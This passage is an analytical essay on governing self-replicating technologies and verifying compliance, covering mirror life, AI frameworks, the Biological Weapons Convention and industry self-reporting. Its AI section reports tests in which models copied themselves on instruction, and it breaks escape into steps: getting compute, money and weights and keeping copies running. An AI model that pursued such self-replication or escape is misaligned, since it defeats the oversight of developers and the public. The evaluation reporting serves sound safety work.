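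Weak spread has a precise meaning. Suppose that each animal carrying the vaccine passes it to R others on average. If R is below 1, the chains of infection die out, and each animal that researchers vaccinate leads on average to this many vaccinated animals, itself included:

1 / (1 − R)

With R = 0.8 the total is five. If R is above 1, the vaccine may keep spreading indefinitely, which would be uncontrolled replication if nobody could stop it. A written norm could therefore permit vaccines with R below 1. But R depends on both the virus and how crowded the animals are, and a mutation could raise it. Cage experiments would give only an estimate, and developers would learn the true figure after release.

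### AI systems that copy themselves

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists met in Beijing and proposed several limits on AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This limit covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. A broader appeal, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as an example.

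The Beijing limit forbids an ability, whether or not a system ever uses it, which makes it stricter than a ban on escape and harder to apply. A model needs much the same abilities for useful work as for copying itself, so a developer could exceed the limit without trying to. Only a test would reveal this, and the result depends heavily on the test. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two openly available models had exceeded the limit. Given suitable tools and told to replicate, one model produced a working copy in half of its trials and the other in nine out of ten. But both started on a machine that already held their weights, that they had permission to use, and that its owner could have switched off.

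In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute used a more demanding breakdown, in which an escaped model would have to obtain computing power and the money to pay for it, get its own weights, install them elsewhere and keep the copy running. The institute tested these abilities separately, in 20 groups of tasks. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 groups. Models still struggled to pass identity checks at companies that rent out computers, and to set up copies that would last. AI systems have since become much better at long computer tasks, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do.

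People can disagree about whether a model can complete a task even when it scores well on each step. If a model succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four in one attempt only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A developer who sets the threshold at 50% for the whole task could report that the model is below it, while a critic using the same data could say that the model passes the test for every step. Repeated attempts would also raise the chance of at least one success, just as additional laboratories raise the chance of at least one violation.

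The companies that set their own thresholds later changed or dropped them. Anthropic's first safety framework, in September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason to apply its next tier of safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to further tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, placed a model that could survive and replicate in the wild at its highest risk level. In April 2025 OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of research subjects, because it now reserved formal thresholds for risks that met several conditions, including being measurable. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself. The February 2025 version dropped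 that threshold and concentrated on other dangers, such as the automation of AI research and models that might deceive their overseers.

By the spring of 2025, the ability to replicate no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards at any of the three companies. There are respectable reasons for these changes, since a model that can copy itself will not necessarily do so, and a copy with no harmful skills may do little damage. But people who had relied on the earlier wording could no longer count on a company to strengthen its safeguards when a model crossed the old threshold, because failing to do so might not violate the new rule.

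### When a company interprets its own rule

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 and treated it as highly capable in cybersecurity. A watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, which OpenAI's own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this ability. Critics said the wording was clear and added that OpenAI had acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

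OpenAI's reading may well be what the drafters intended. Even so, the company decided both what the clause meant and whether its product satisfied it, and it explained the ambiguity only after the release. An outside arbiter might have reached the same answer with more credibility. (California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a court may eventually have to interpret one.)

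Anthropic openly changed the text of its policy. The earlier version committed it to pause the training or release of a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, published the same month, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that tests often did not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In return, it promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

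Critics objected that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise just as keeping it might become expensive. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment when people would raise the alarm. Anthropic's point about competitors is serious, but it was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise. The weakness of the tests is a better reason for change, though it could also justify more caution.

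The earlier condition for deterrence assumed that the rule stays fixed. A company that can rewrite the rule has another way out. Let C be the cost of a revision, which is mostly bad publicity and lost trust. As before, G is the gain from the forbidden act, q the chance of detection and punishment, and L the loss from the punishment. A company that weighs only these will keep to the original rule if

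q × L > G and C > G

Suppose the forbidden release is worth $500 million to the company, and a violation would bring an expected penalty of $2 billion. The company will not break the rule. But if revising the rule costs only $50 million in lost goodwill, the company will revise it and then release the model without violating it. Raising the penalty would not prevent this, because the penalty applies only to violations.

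Rules still need revision, especially in a field where knowledge changes quickly. Adamala and colleagues wanted regular reviews of the limits on mirror life in case research opened new routes to it. Devaraj and colleagues treat each barrier as a place to stop and reassess, after which society may decide to move it. They would involve the public as well as experts, because scientists who propose limits often guess at what the public values. Cuéllar and colleagues add that some scientists may have an interest in protecting their own research. Zhu, whose group is trying to build a mirror ribosome, has a stake in where the limit is set, but also knows better than almost anyone how hard the next step would be. A review panel could hear Zhu's evidence without giving Zhu a vote. AI companies could similarly let an outside body rule on disputed wording, and could apply any weakened rule only after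 releasing the model that prompted the change.

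## What outsiders can observe, and the ban on biological weapons

A precise rule is of little use if nobody can find out whether laboratories are following it. Suppose two rival governments agree not to build a mirror ribosome, and neither trusts the other. The surest check would be for each to let the other's inspectors open every freezer and read every notebook. But the inspectors would also see unpublished drug research, and perhaps the country's preparations against germ warfare, so even a government that had kept its promise might refuse to let them in.

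The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman put this trade-off at the centre of *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but the same transparency can help an enemy plan an attack. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one. One of their examples is Iraq, which destroyed most of its forbidden weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War but kept obstructing UN inspectors, partly because what the inspectors learned about its security forces could have helped the United States overthrow its government.

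Suppose a government will break a treaty unless it faces at least a 50% chance of discovery each year. If forbidden work looks nothing like permitted work, one visit a year might be enough to give inspectors that chance. If the two look alike, each visit might have only a 5% chance of exposing a violation. By the same formula as for the chance of at least one violation, inspectors then need 14 independent visits a year to get above 50%. Suppose also that the treaty is worth $100 million a year to the inspected government. It will accept 14 visits if each gives away secrets worth $2 million, costing it $28 million in total, but not if each gives away $10 million, costing it $140 million.

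### Distinguishability and integration

The chance of discovery per visit and the cost of each visit depend heavily on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, linked the chance of discovery to **distinguishability**, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judged this by what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses develop along separate paths, how armed forces deploy the military version, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a tank for growing bacteria looks the same whether the bacteria are for a vaccine or a weapon.

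**Integration** means how widely armed forces and businesses use a technology, and so how much else an inspector would see. It tends to rise as a technology becomes cheaper and gains more uses. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors at a drone factory might learn how the country makes many other military drones and pick up trade secrets about batteries and motors.

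Vaynman and Volpe then tried to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry one, since the industrial revolution. They found 24, which gave 29 cases because some changed character over time.

| Combination | Expected difficulty | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, niche | Small | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, niche | Inspectors need close access, but states can often tolerate it | 6 | Nuclear technology |
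| Easy to distinguish, widely used | Inspections expose secrets, but states can limit them or do without | 16 | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish, widely used | Inspectors need close access and states cannot tolerate it | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". Its five cases are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, space technology after 1970 and biotechnology after 1953. Governments failed to agree on limits for the first four. For biotechnology, they agreed to a treaty banning biological weapons, but Vaynman and Volpe consider it badly flawed because nobody could verify compliance.

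The most convincing evidence comes from technologies that moved from one combination to another. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union launched its missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, but the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch pads. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

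Arms control in space became harder as satellites changed. The 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit needed no inspectors, because early military and scientific satellites were easy to tell apart. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it, and armies and companies had come to depend on satellites for many other things. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union also changed over these years, but the two countries signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making no progress, so bad relations cannot be the whole explanation.

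Five cases are not many, and few governments have ever had a reason to ban motor vehicles. However, Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as semiconductors because no government had seriously tried to limit them. Including them would have added many more failures to the dead zone and made the theory look better than it is.

Biotechnology has few military uses but many civilian ones, which makes it more awkward to classify. Chemical technology has the same scores, but Vaynman and Volpe put it with nuclear technology, where inspections are possible, and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. They decided by studying whether military or commercial concerns had mattered more in each set of negotiations. That is reasonable history, but it means they used the negotiations to classify the technologies and then used the classifications to explain the negotiations. They rate the support that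 modern biotechnology gives their theory as only moderate.

### Where replicators fit

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An outsider would need to examine the inner workings of a system to know what it was for, and governments would fear giving away secrets about everything else that used similar software. A rule against self-copying has much the same problem. A file of model weights looks the same from outside whether or not the model can copy itself. Finding out requires someone to run the model, which may also be writing the company's software and working for an army. (Monitoring the computers might reveal less about the model.)

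Vaynman and Volpe do not discuss molecular manufacturing or mirror cells, so where these technologies fall in the scheme is an inference. If molecular manufacturing worked as Drexler imagined, one factory could make both surgical instruments and weapon parts, and cheap factories would spread through the economy. Those two traits would put the technology in the dead zone. The Foresight rule has a much narrower target, autonomous replicators. An engineer with full access could check a machine for the two components in Jacobstein's definition. But to show that a country had no replicators, inspectors would have to search ordinary molecular factories, which would expose the owners' secrets.

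Enforcement looks more promising for mirror cells. Testing a sample would identify a mirror bacterium, because its amino acids turn polarised light in the opposite direction from ordinary ones, but the laboratory would look like any other from outside. Few groups have the necessary skills, though, and mirror biology has no obvious military use and only a small commercial one. For now it resembles nuclear technology, which is hard to distinguish from a distance but specialised enough for states to accept inspectors. This could change if mirror drugs sold well and every large drug company opened a mirror chemistry department. Zhu's plan to write the rules only after scientists have built an ordinary cell risks delaying negotiations until inspections would be a greater burden on industry.

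For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use them instead of what states possess. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach to germ warfare, banning the use of biological weapons but letting countries make and keep them. An attack is generally easier to notice than a stockpile. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can respond only after the damage is done, and for an escaped replicator that is too late.

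### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975, went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006, explains the central idea in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A member may hold a germ or toxin only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This wording covers organisms that nobody has yet discovered or made, so it presumably covers a mirror bacterium built as a weapon. But an observer cannot see the purpose for which a germ is held, and a hundred litres of anthrax bacteria may be a sensible quantity for a vaccine maker but an alarming one for a university.

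The treaty did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the drafters left out verification because it would have required inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government would not accept. The United States did not insist on inspections. It had renounced its own biological weapons in November 1969, thought such weapons had little military value, and assumed the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating.

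Vaynman and Volpe also think the spread of biology through science and business discouraged the drafters from including inspections. That explains the later negotiations better than the original ones. The treaty's text was finished before scientists learned to splice genes in 1973. By Vaynman and Volpe's own account, biotechnology became a large commercial field only after that, and US regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982.

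### Biopreparat

The American assumption was wrong. In 1974, a year before the treaty came into force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines, antibiotics and other products for medicine and farming. Some of its institutes did make them, but Biopreparat also worked secretly with the army to turn anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, estimated that it employed about 30,000 people, roughly half the Soviet programme's workforce.

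Alibek had earlier run a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. He later claimed that it could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent if the Soviet Union had mobilised for war. Most of this capacity stood idle in peacetime, so an inspector would have found very large fermenters but no stockpile.

The clearest outward sign of the programme was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. In April 1979 spores escaped from an army laboratory there and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government suspected an accident with biological weapons but could not inspect the site. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who advised the government, found the Soviet explanation plausible for years.

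In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city. They interviewed survivors and the families of the dead, and worked out where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and animals had died further along the same line. The team needed no secret documents for this work, but foreigners couldn't get into the city to do it until thirteen years after the outbreak, following a change of government.

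Western governments knew little about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme much larger than intelligence services had suspected. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat institutes.

The visitors saw chambers for testing airborne germs, and more production capacity than vaccine work could easily justify. At an institute near Novosibirsk, an employee mentioned work on the smallpox virus, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow, but senior staff denied it. The visitors left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts insisted that all the work was defensive, and the visitors had found no single room or machine that proved otherwise. Alibek, who helped to organise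 the deception, later said that staff had removed incriminating equipment and used up the visitors' time with speeches and long meals.

That December Alibek joined a Soviet team that inspected American sites. He found no weapons programme, but by his account officials in Moscow wanted the team to report that there was one. He left Biopreparat soon afterwards and moved to the United States.

In 1992, Britain, Russia and the United States agreed on further visits. Western experts saw several more civilian plants over the next two years, but the arrangement collapsed before they could enter Russia's military biological laboratories. Visitors could tell that a site had far more equipment than its official work required, but not what the staff had intended, what they had taken away, or what was happening at the sites that stayed closed.

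### The draft protocol

Meanwhile the treaty's members had asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993 the group examined 21 measures. Some needed no access to facilities, such as reading scientific publications or studying satellite pictures. Others required going inside to interview staff, take samples, check records or install monitoring instruments. For each measure the experts considered how well it would distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, how much it would cost, and whether it could expose commercial secrets.

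They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some would be useful in combination. If a country declares that a vaccine plant has two large fermenters, the declaration alone proves little. But visitors who find six fermenters there, and purchase records for ten, can ask about the discrepancies.

Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by 2001. Under the draft, governments would declare their most relevant sites, including biodefence laboratories, and a new international organisation would visit some of them. The organisation could also investigate a suspected violation at a member's request. In July 2001 the US government rejected the draft. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to stop a cheat and would put American biodefence and company secrets at risk.

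The first half of this objection was strong. A government could leave a secret laboratory off its list, and the laboratory could be small. In a project called Bacchus, a US defence agency had recently built a small plant in Nevada with commercial equipment to see how easily somebody could produce germs without special supplies. Staff there grew a harmless relative of anthrax.

Newspaper reporters revealed Bacchus and other secret biodefence projects in September 2001, and some arms control experts doubted that all of them were legal under the treaty. The United States had wanted to protect such work from inspectors, but other countries had good reason to ask about it. Biotechnology companies' secrets were more clearly legitimate. Vaynman and Volpe report that these companies fought inspections much harder than chemical companies did, because biotechnology was a young field and a competitor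 could learn a lot from one look at a process.

Supporters of the draft complained that American negotiators had pressed for weaker provisions for visits and then rejected the result as too weak. Many delegates wanted to go on without the United States, but the negotiators worked by consensus. CBW Events points out that the talks could have continued without the consensus requirement.

### Yearly declarations

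Members agreed in 1986 to submit yearly declarations describing their relevant laboratories and activities. The Soviet Union was among the first to submit one, when Biopreparat was near its greatest size.

Participation has been low but is rising. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, fewer than half of the members submitted a declaration in most years, and the share first passed half in 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 declarations in 2023, 113 in 2024 (about 60% of the 189 members), and 101 by mid-August 2025. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, citing the treaty's support unit, reports that 74 of the 113 governments restricted access to their 2024 declarations, leaving 39 public, from about a fifth of the membership.

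Members disagree about whether they have to submit declarations, and the treaty has no body to analyse them. Most specialists also think the declarations contain too little detail to judge compliance. Preparing them may still help governments domestically, because each government has to find out which of its ministries and laboratories are doing relevant work. It would struggle to enforce the ban without knowing this.

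### The 2022 working group

After 2001, the treaty's members made little progress on verification for two decades. In December 2022 they created a working group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The group's seven topics included compliance and verification. Members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not.

On 23 September 2025, while the group was still meeting, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by someone with 29 years of experience at the treaty's meetings, describes what followed. The US government published no plan and gave the working group no paper. In December it held a lunchtime event in Geneva, where Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno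 suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only at the end and did not explain how AI would help with it.

The Georgetown Security Studies Review article is more hopeful and more specific. It proposes a voluntary one-year trial of software that would compare each country's declaration with its scientific papers, patents, budgets and equipment purchases. The software could flag an institute that had suddenly stopped publishing or had bought equipment that did not match its stated work. Human analysts would check the result, and the country could reply. The article warns that open countries would attract the most suspicion because they publish the most data, while secretive countries would leave the software little to analyze.

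Even a very good detection system would raise mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose ten of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories are breaking the rule, and the system flags 90% of the violators and only 1% of the others. It would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. This would greatly help inspectors, who could visit about 109 laboratories instead of 10,000, but without inspections most of the alarms would be accusations that nobody could settle. AI might reduce the amount of access that verification requires, but some laboratories would still have to let inspectors in.

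By February 2026 the working group's own members agreed on a more modest step, which was for the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, to create another group to study compliance and verification. The United States wanted the new group to concentrate on the articles that ban weapons and require their destruction, while others wanted to include the article that promises peaceful cooperation. Members also argued over the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", with some delegations saying that verification without legal force had never worked.

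In August the group met again for a week. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. That figure overstates their progress, because nothing counts until they agree on the whole document, and they had left many of the hardest questions until last. They had settled most of the wording on verification but were still divided over when the new bodies should need consensus and what the yearly meetings of members could decide. They also had a long-running dispute about trade, in which some countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and exporters want to keep the right to refuse. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a commentary by two staff members of a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also describes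 these export controls as deeply contested.

Most delegations broadly supported the draft, but Russia and Iran had raised the most objections in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement in December. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in a message to the delegates that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance. Adopting the draft would only lead to more talks on verification from 2027.

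### Biology or politics?

American officials have often argued that nobody can verify a ban on biological weapons. The equipment is ordinary, a small culture can grow into a large one within days, and staff can sterilise a room before inspectors arrive. The 1991 visits partly support this view, because the experts could not prove their case to an unwilling host even with a defector's account to guide them.

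But politics explains much of the history. The Soviet Union refused inspections in 1972, before there was much of a biotechnology industry to protect. One government ended the negotiations in 2001, and the current dispute over exports is unrelated to what an inspector can see in a fermenter. Vaynman and Volpe themselves score biological and chemical technologies as equally hard to verify, yet governments created an inspectorate only for chemical weapons. The difference arose partly because chemical companies had fewer secrets left to lose, and partly because officials persuaded them to accept inspections.

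The two sides also tend to have different violations in mind. Suppose a country has 400 relevant sites and inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year. If 40 sites belong to a programme like Biopreparat, the inspectors have about an 88% chance of reaching at least one in a given year. If there is only one secret laboratory, the chance is 5%. Inspectors would still have to recognise what they saw, as the 1991 visitors did. Inspections might therefore have made a very large programme much harder to hide, so the claim that biology is inherently unverifiable seems too strong for programmes of that size.

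That argument is much more persuasive for a single small laboratory. This may be tolerable for a military treaty, because a state usually needs more than one laboratory to wage biological war. Guthrie argues that the BWC has helped to prevent the wide spread of biological weapons, even without inspectors, though it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of generals who thought the weapons useless. A ban on mirror bacteria has less room for error, and random visits would be unlikely to find a single team with one successful culture. A colleague who knew about the work, as Pasechnik did, would have a much better chance of exposing it.

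## Self-assessment and public reporting

The cheapest way to find out whether a laboratory follows a rule is to ask it. The laboratory already has the information, it does not have to admit outsiders, and nobody has to pay for inspectors. Self-reporting is therefore very common, from the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention to the pledges of AI companies. It is also the weakest check, because an honest answer might hurt the people who fill in the form.

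*A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, 2021) collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. About two-thirds had no public means of ensuring compliance. Some of these may have had private means, but outsiders could not tell which.

### The Foresight scorecards

Jacobstein's 2004 version of the Foresight Guidelines has three scorecards, one each for nanotechnology professionals, industry and governments. Users score themselves on each line from 0 (no compliance) to 5 (high compliance). The professional and industry scorecards have eight lines each, for a maximum of 40, and the government scorecard has eleven, for a maximum of 55. According to the Foresight Institute, Jacobstein had noticed that self-assessment was becoming a standard part of quality programmes in business and government.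 The drafters thought precise scoring could wait, since they mainly wanted people to move from discussing the recommendations in general to checking their own compliance.

A total score can hide the most important answer. On the professionals' list, three of the eight lines concern self-replicating machines. Two restrict their use, and the third says that anyone who builds them should keep the designs secure. The other five cover topics such as public health and the whole life cycle of a product. A laboratory that built replicators with no approval and no security, but did everything else perfectly, would score 25 out of 40. That score makes the laboratory look fairly responsible, although it has broken the one rule whose violation could be irreversible. It would make more sense to treat those three lines as pass or fail.

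Rothblatt raised a simpler objection in a 2005 lecture, that the Guidelines do not tell users what to do with a score. A developer with 12 points does not have to stop work, improve, or show anyone the result. The government list did suggest cheaper insurance for firms that certify their compliance, and it would have limited replicator technology to people who had agreed to follow the Guidelines. Rothblatt assumed that such people would probably need a perfect score. But attaching rewards to the scores would make them less reliable, because someone who needs 40 points to get a licence will tend to report 40 even if their true score is lower.

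Rothblatt's alternative, published in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (Vita-More, Rothblatt and Blumberg, 2006), was a treaty giving one organisation, IntelRep, the exclusive right to make self-replicating machines worldwide. Every member country would receive a small share free and could buy more. IntelRep would run competing laboratories in Asia, in the Americas and in Europe or Africa, and fund itself by selling its products. In return, members would let it monitor the nanotechnology companies on their territory and prosecute anyone who built replicators independently. The model was Intelsat, a treaty organisation that sold satellite capacity to its members for resale.

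The plan's one clear advantage is that fewer laboratories could commit a violation. If three laboratories each have a 1% yearly chance of a violation, the chance of at least one is about 3%, compared with 87% for 200 such laboratories. This comparison assumes that monitoring keeps everyone else out and that IntelRep's laboratories would be no more dangerous than ordinary ones. The second assumption is doubtful, because they would be building replicators on purpose. Rothblatt even wanted IntelRep to be able to release some replicators in the open to limit disasters, with the consent of representatives of the people affected. The Foresight rule forbids this. She also thought the profit motive would usefully encourage managers to take risks, which seems undesirable in the only maker of a machine that nobody can recall. And since IntelRep would both sell replicators and inspect for them, it would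 be checking itself, which is the same problem as self-reporting.

### Responsible Care

The scorecards never had a real test because no molecular manufacturer existed to fill them in. The US chemical industry, however, has run a large self-assessment programme, and researchers could compare its members' promises with their pollution.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme has ten principles and six codes, which together contain more than 100 management practices. Until 2002 it did not require outside certification, and each firm assessed its own progress every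 year and had its chief executive sign the result.

The codes told firms which practices to adopt but set no targets for results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much, so a firm could have complied with a trivial change such as using less office paper. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other.

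There were reasonable arguments that this might work anyway. Chief executives compared their firms' progress in private meetings, where falling behind could be embarrassing. Managers might gradually come to see cleaner production as part of their job, and firms could learn cheap methods from each other. Economists were more sceptical and predicted two problems. One was moral hazard, which here means that a firm makes less effort after joining because membership already protects its reputation. The other was adverse selection, in which a programme attracts the wrong members because its organisers cannot tell good ones from bad.

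Suppose membership costs $1 million a year in paperwork. A firm with a dirty reputation expects membership to save it $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers. A firm that everyone already knows to be clean expects to save only $500,000. If nobody checks the members' pollution, the dirty firm joins and the clean one stays out, so customers who take membership as a sign of cleanliness will misjudge both firms.

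In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme by comparing firms that had joined with firms that had not, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 plants. US law requires larger plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and classed a plant as dirty for its type if it released more.

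King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known ones. This fits adverse selection but doesn't prove it, because dirty firms also have the most to learn from other firms. Dirty firms also didn't rush to join after 1990, and clean ones didn't leave. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster on pollution, and in one of their two main statistical models, members improved more slowly than non-members.

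That comparison would understate the programme's benefit if firms joined because they were finding it hard to clean up. The second model compared each firm before and after joining. It showed no significant difference, but the estimate was imprecise because few firms had changed their membership status.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), tried to solve this problem with data on 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Suppose local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to belong, but the New Jersey rules don't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could use such differences in membership to estimate the effect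 of the programme itself. For firms with a single plant, they used other factors, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began.

Members' plants did not cut their toxic air pollution per employee compared with similar plants outside the programme. The main estimate was consistent with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Some versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7–9%. The average plant's pollution per employee was falling by about 6% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel more than a year of progress. Only about 1% of the participating plants showed a significant reduction due to the programme.

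The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper for a firm to clean up another. This is debatable, although the statistical checks found no sign of a problem. Both studies would also miss any benefit that spread to non-members, and the codes did ask members to help their suppliers and customers. Still, two research teams using different methods failed to find the promised improvement. The result applies to Responsible Care before 2002, when it had neither outside certification nor penalties. It is strong evidence against copying that design, but weaker evidence against self-regulation in general. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which twice passed its assessments of a plant to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

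The chemical industry was also unusually easy to study, because pollution is measurable and the law already required plants to report it. Without those figures, anyone judging Responsible Care would have had only the signed self-assessments. Someone who wants to know whether laboratories are keeping a promise about replicators is in roughly that position.

### Firms that do not answer

Firms had to take part in Responsible Care to stay in their trade association, but when a programme is optional, many don't take part. In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to volunteer what they knew about the nanomaterials they made or used. These were ordinary products such as carbon nanotubes, not molecular machines. The agency had planned for roughly 200 firms, but only about 30 had taken part when the programme ended in December 2009. Only four agreed to the more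 demanding part, which was to produce new safety data. In early 2009 the EPA estimated that the reports left out around 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

A firm had little to gain by answering. It would have to use staff time, risk exposing trade secrets, and perhaps give the EPA grounds to regulate its product, while a rival that didn't answer would suffer nothing. The EPA could not tell from the replies whether the firms that didn't reply were safe, because firms with good data and nothing to hide are the most likely to volunteer.

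### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to protect model weights from theft, test powerful new models for dangers, including the capacity to copy themselves, and publish reports on their models' abilities and limits. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. The White House set up no system for monitoring whether the companies kept the commitments as a whole.

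Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to fill this gap in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original wording. For the commitment on model weights, for example, they asked whether the company has security practices for its weights, whether it has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

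The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give this average as 23% in another passage. Changing one company's score from zero to full marks would account for the difference, which shows how much an average based on a few yes-or-no questions can depend on one judgement.

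A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help someone steal them. A company with strong security that publishes nothing about it would therefore get the same score as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they argue that companies could disclose more without weakening their security, since at least one company had published evidence on each of the three questions.

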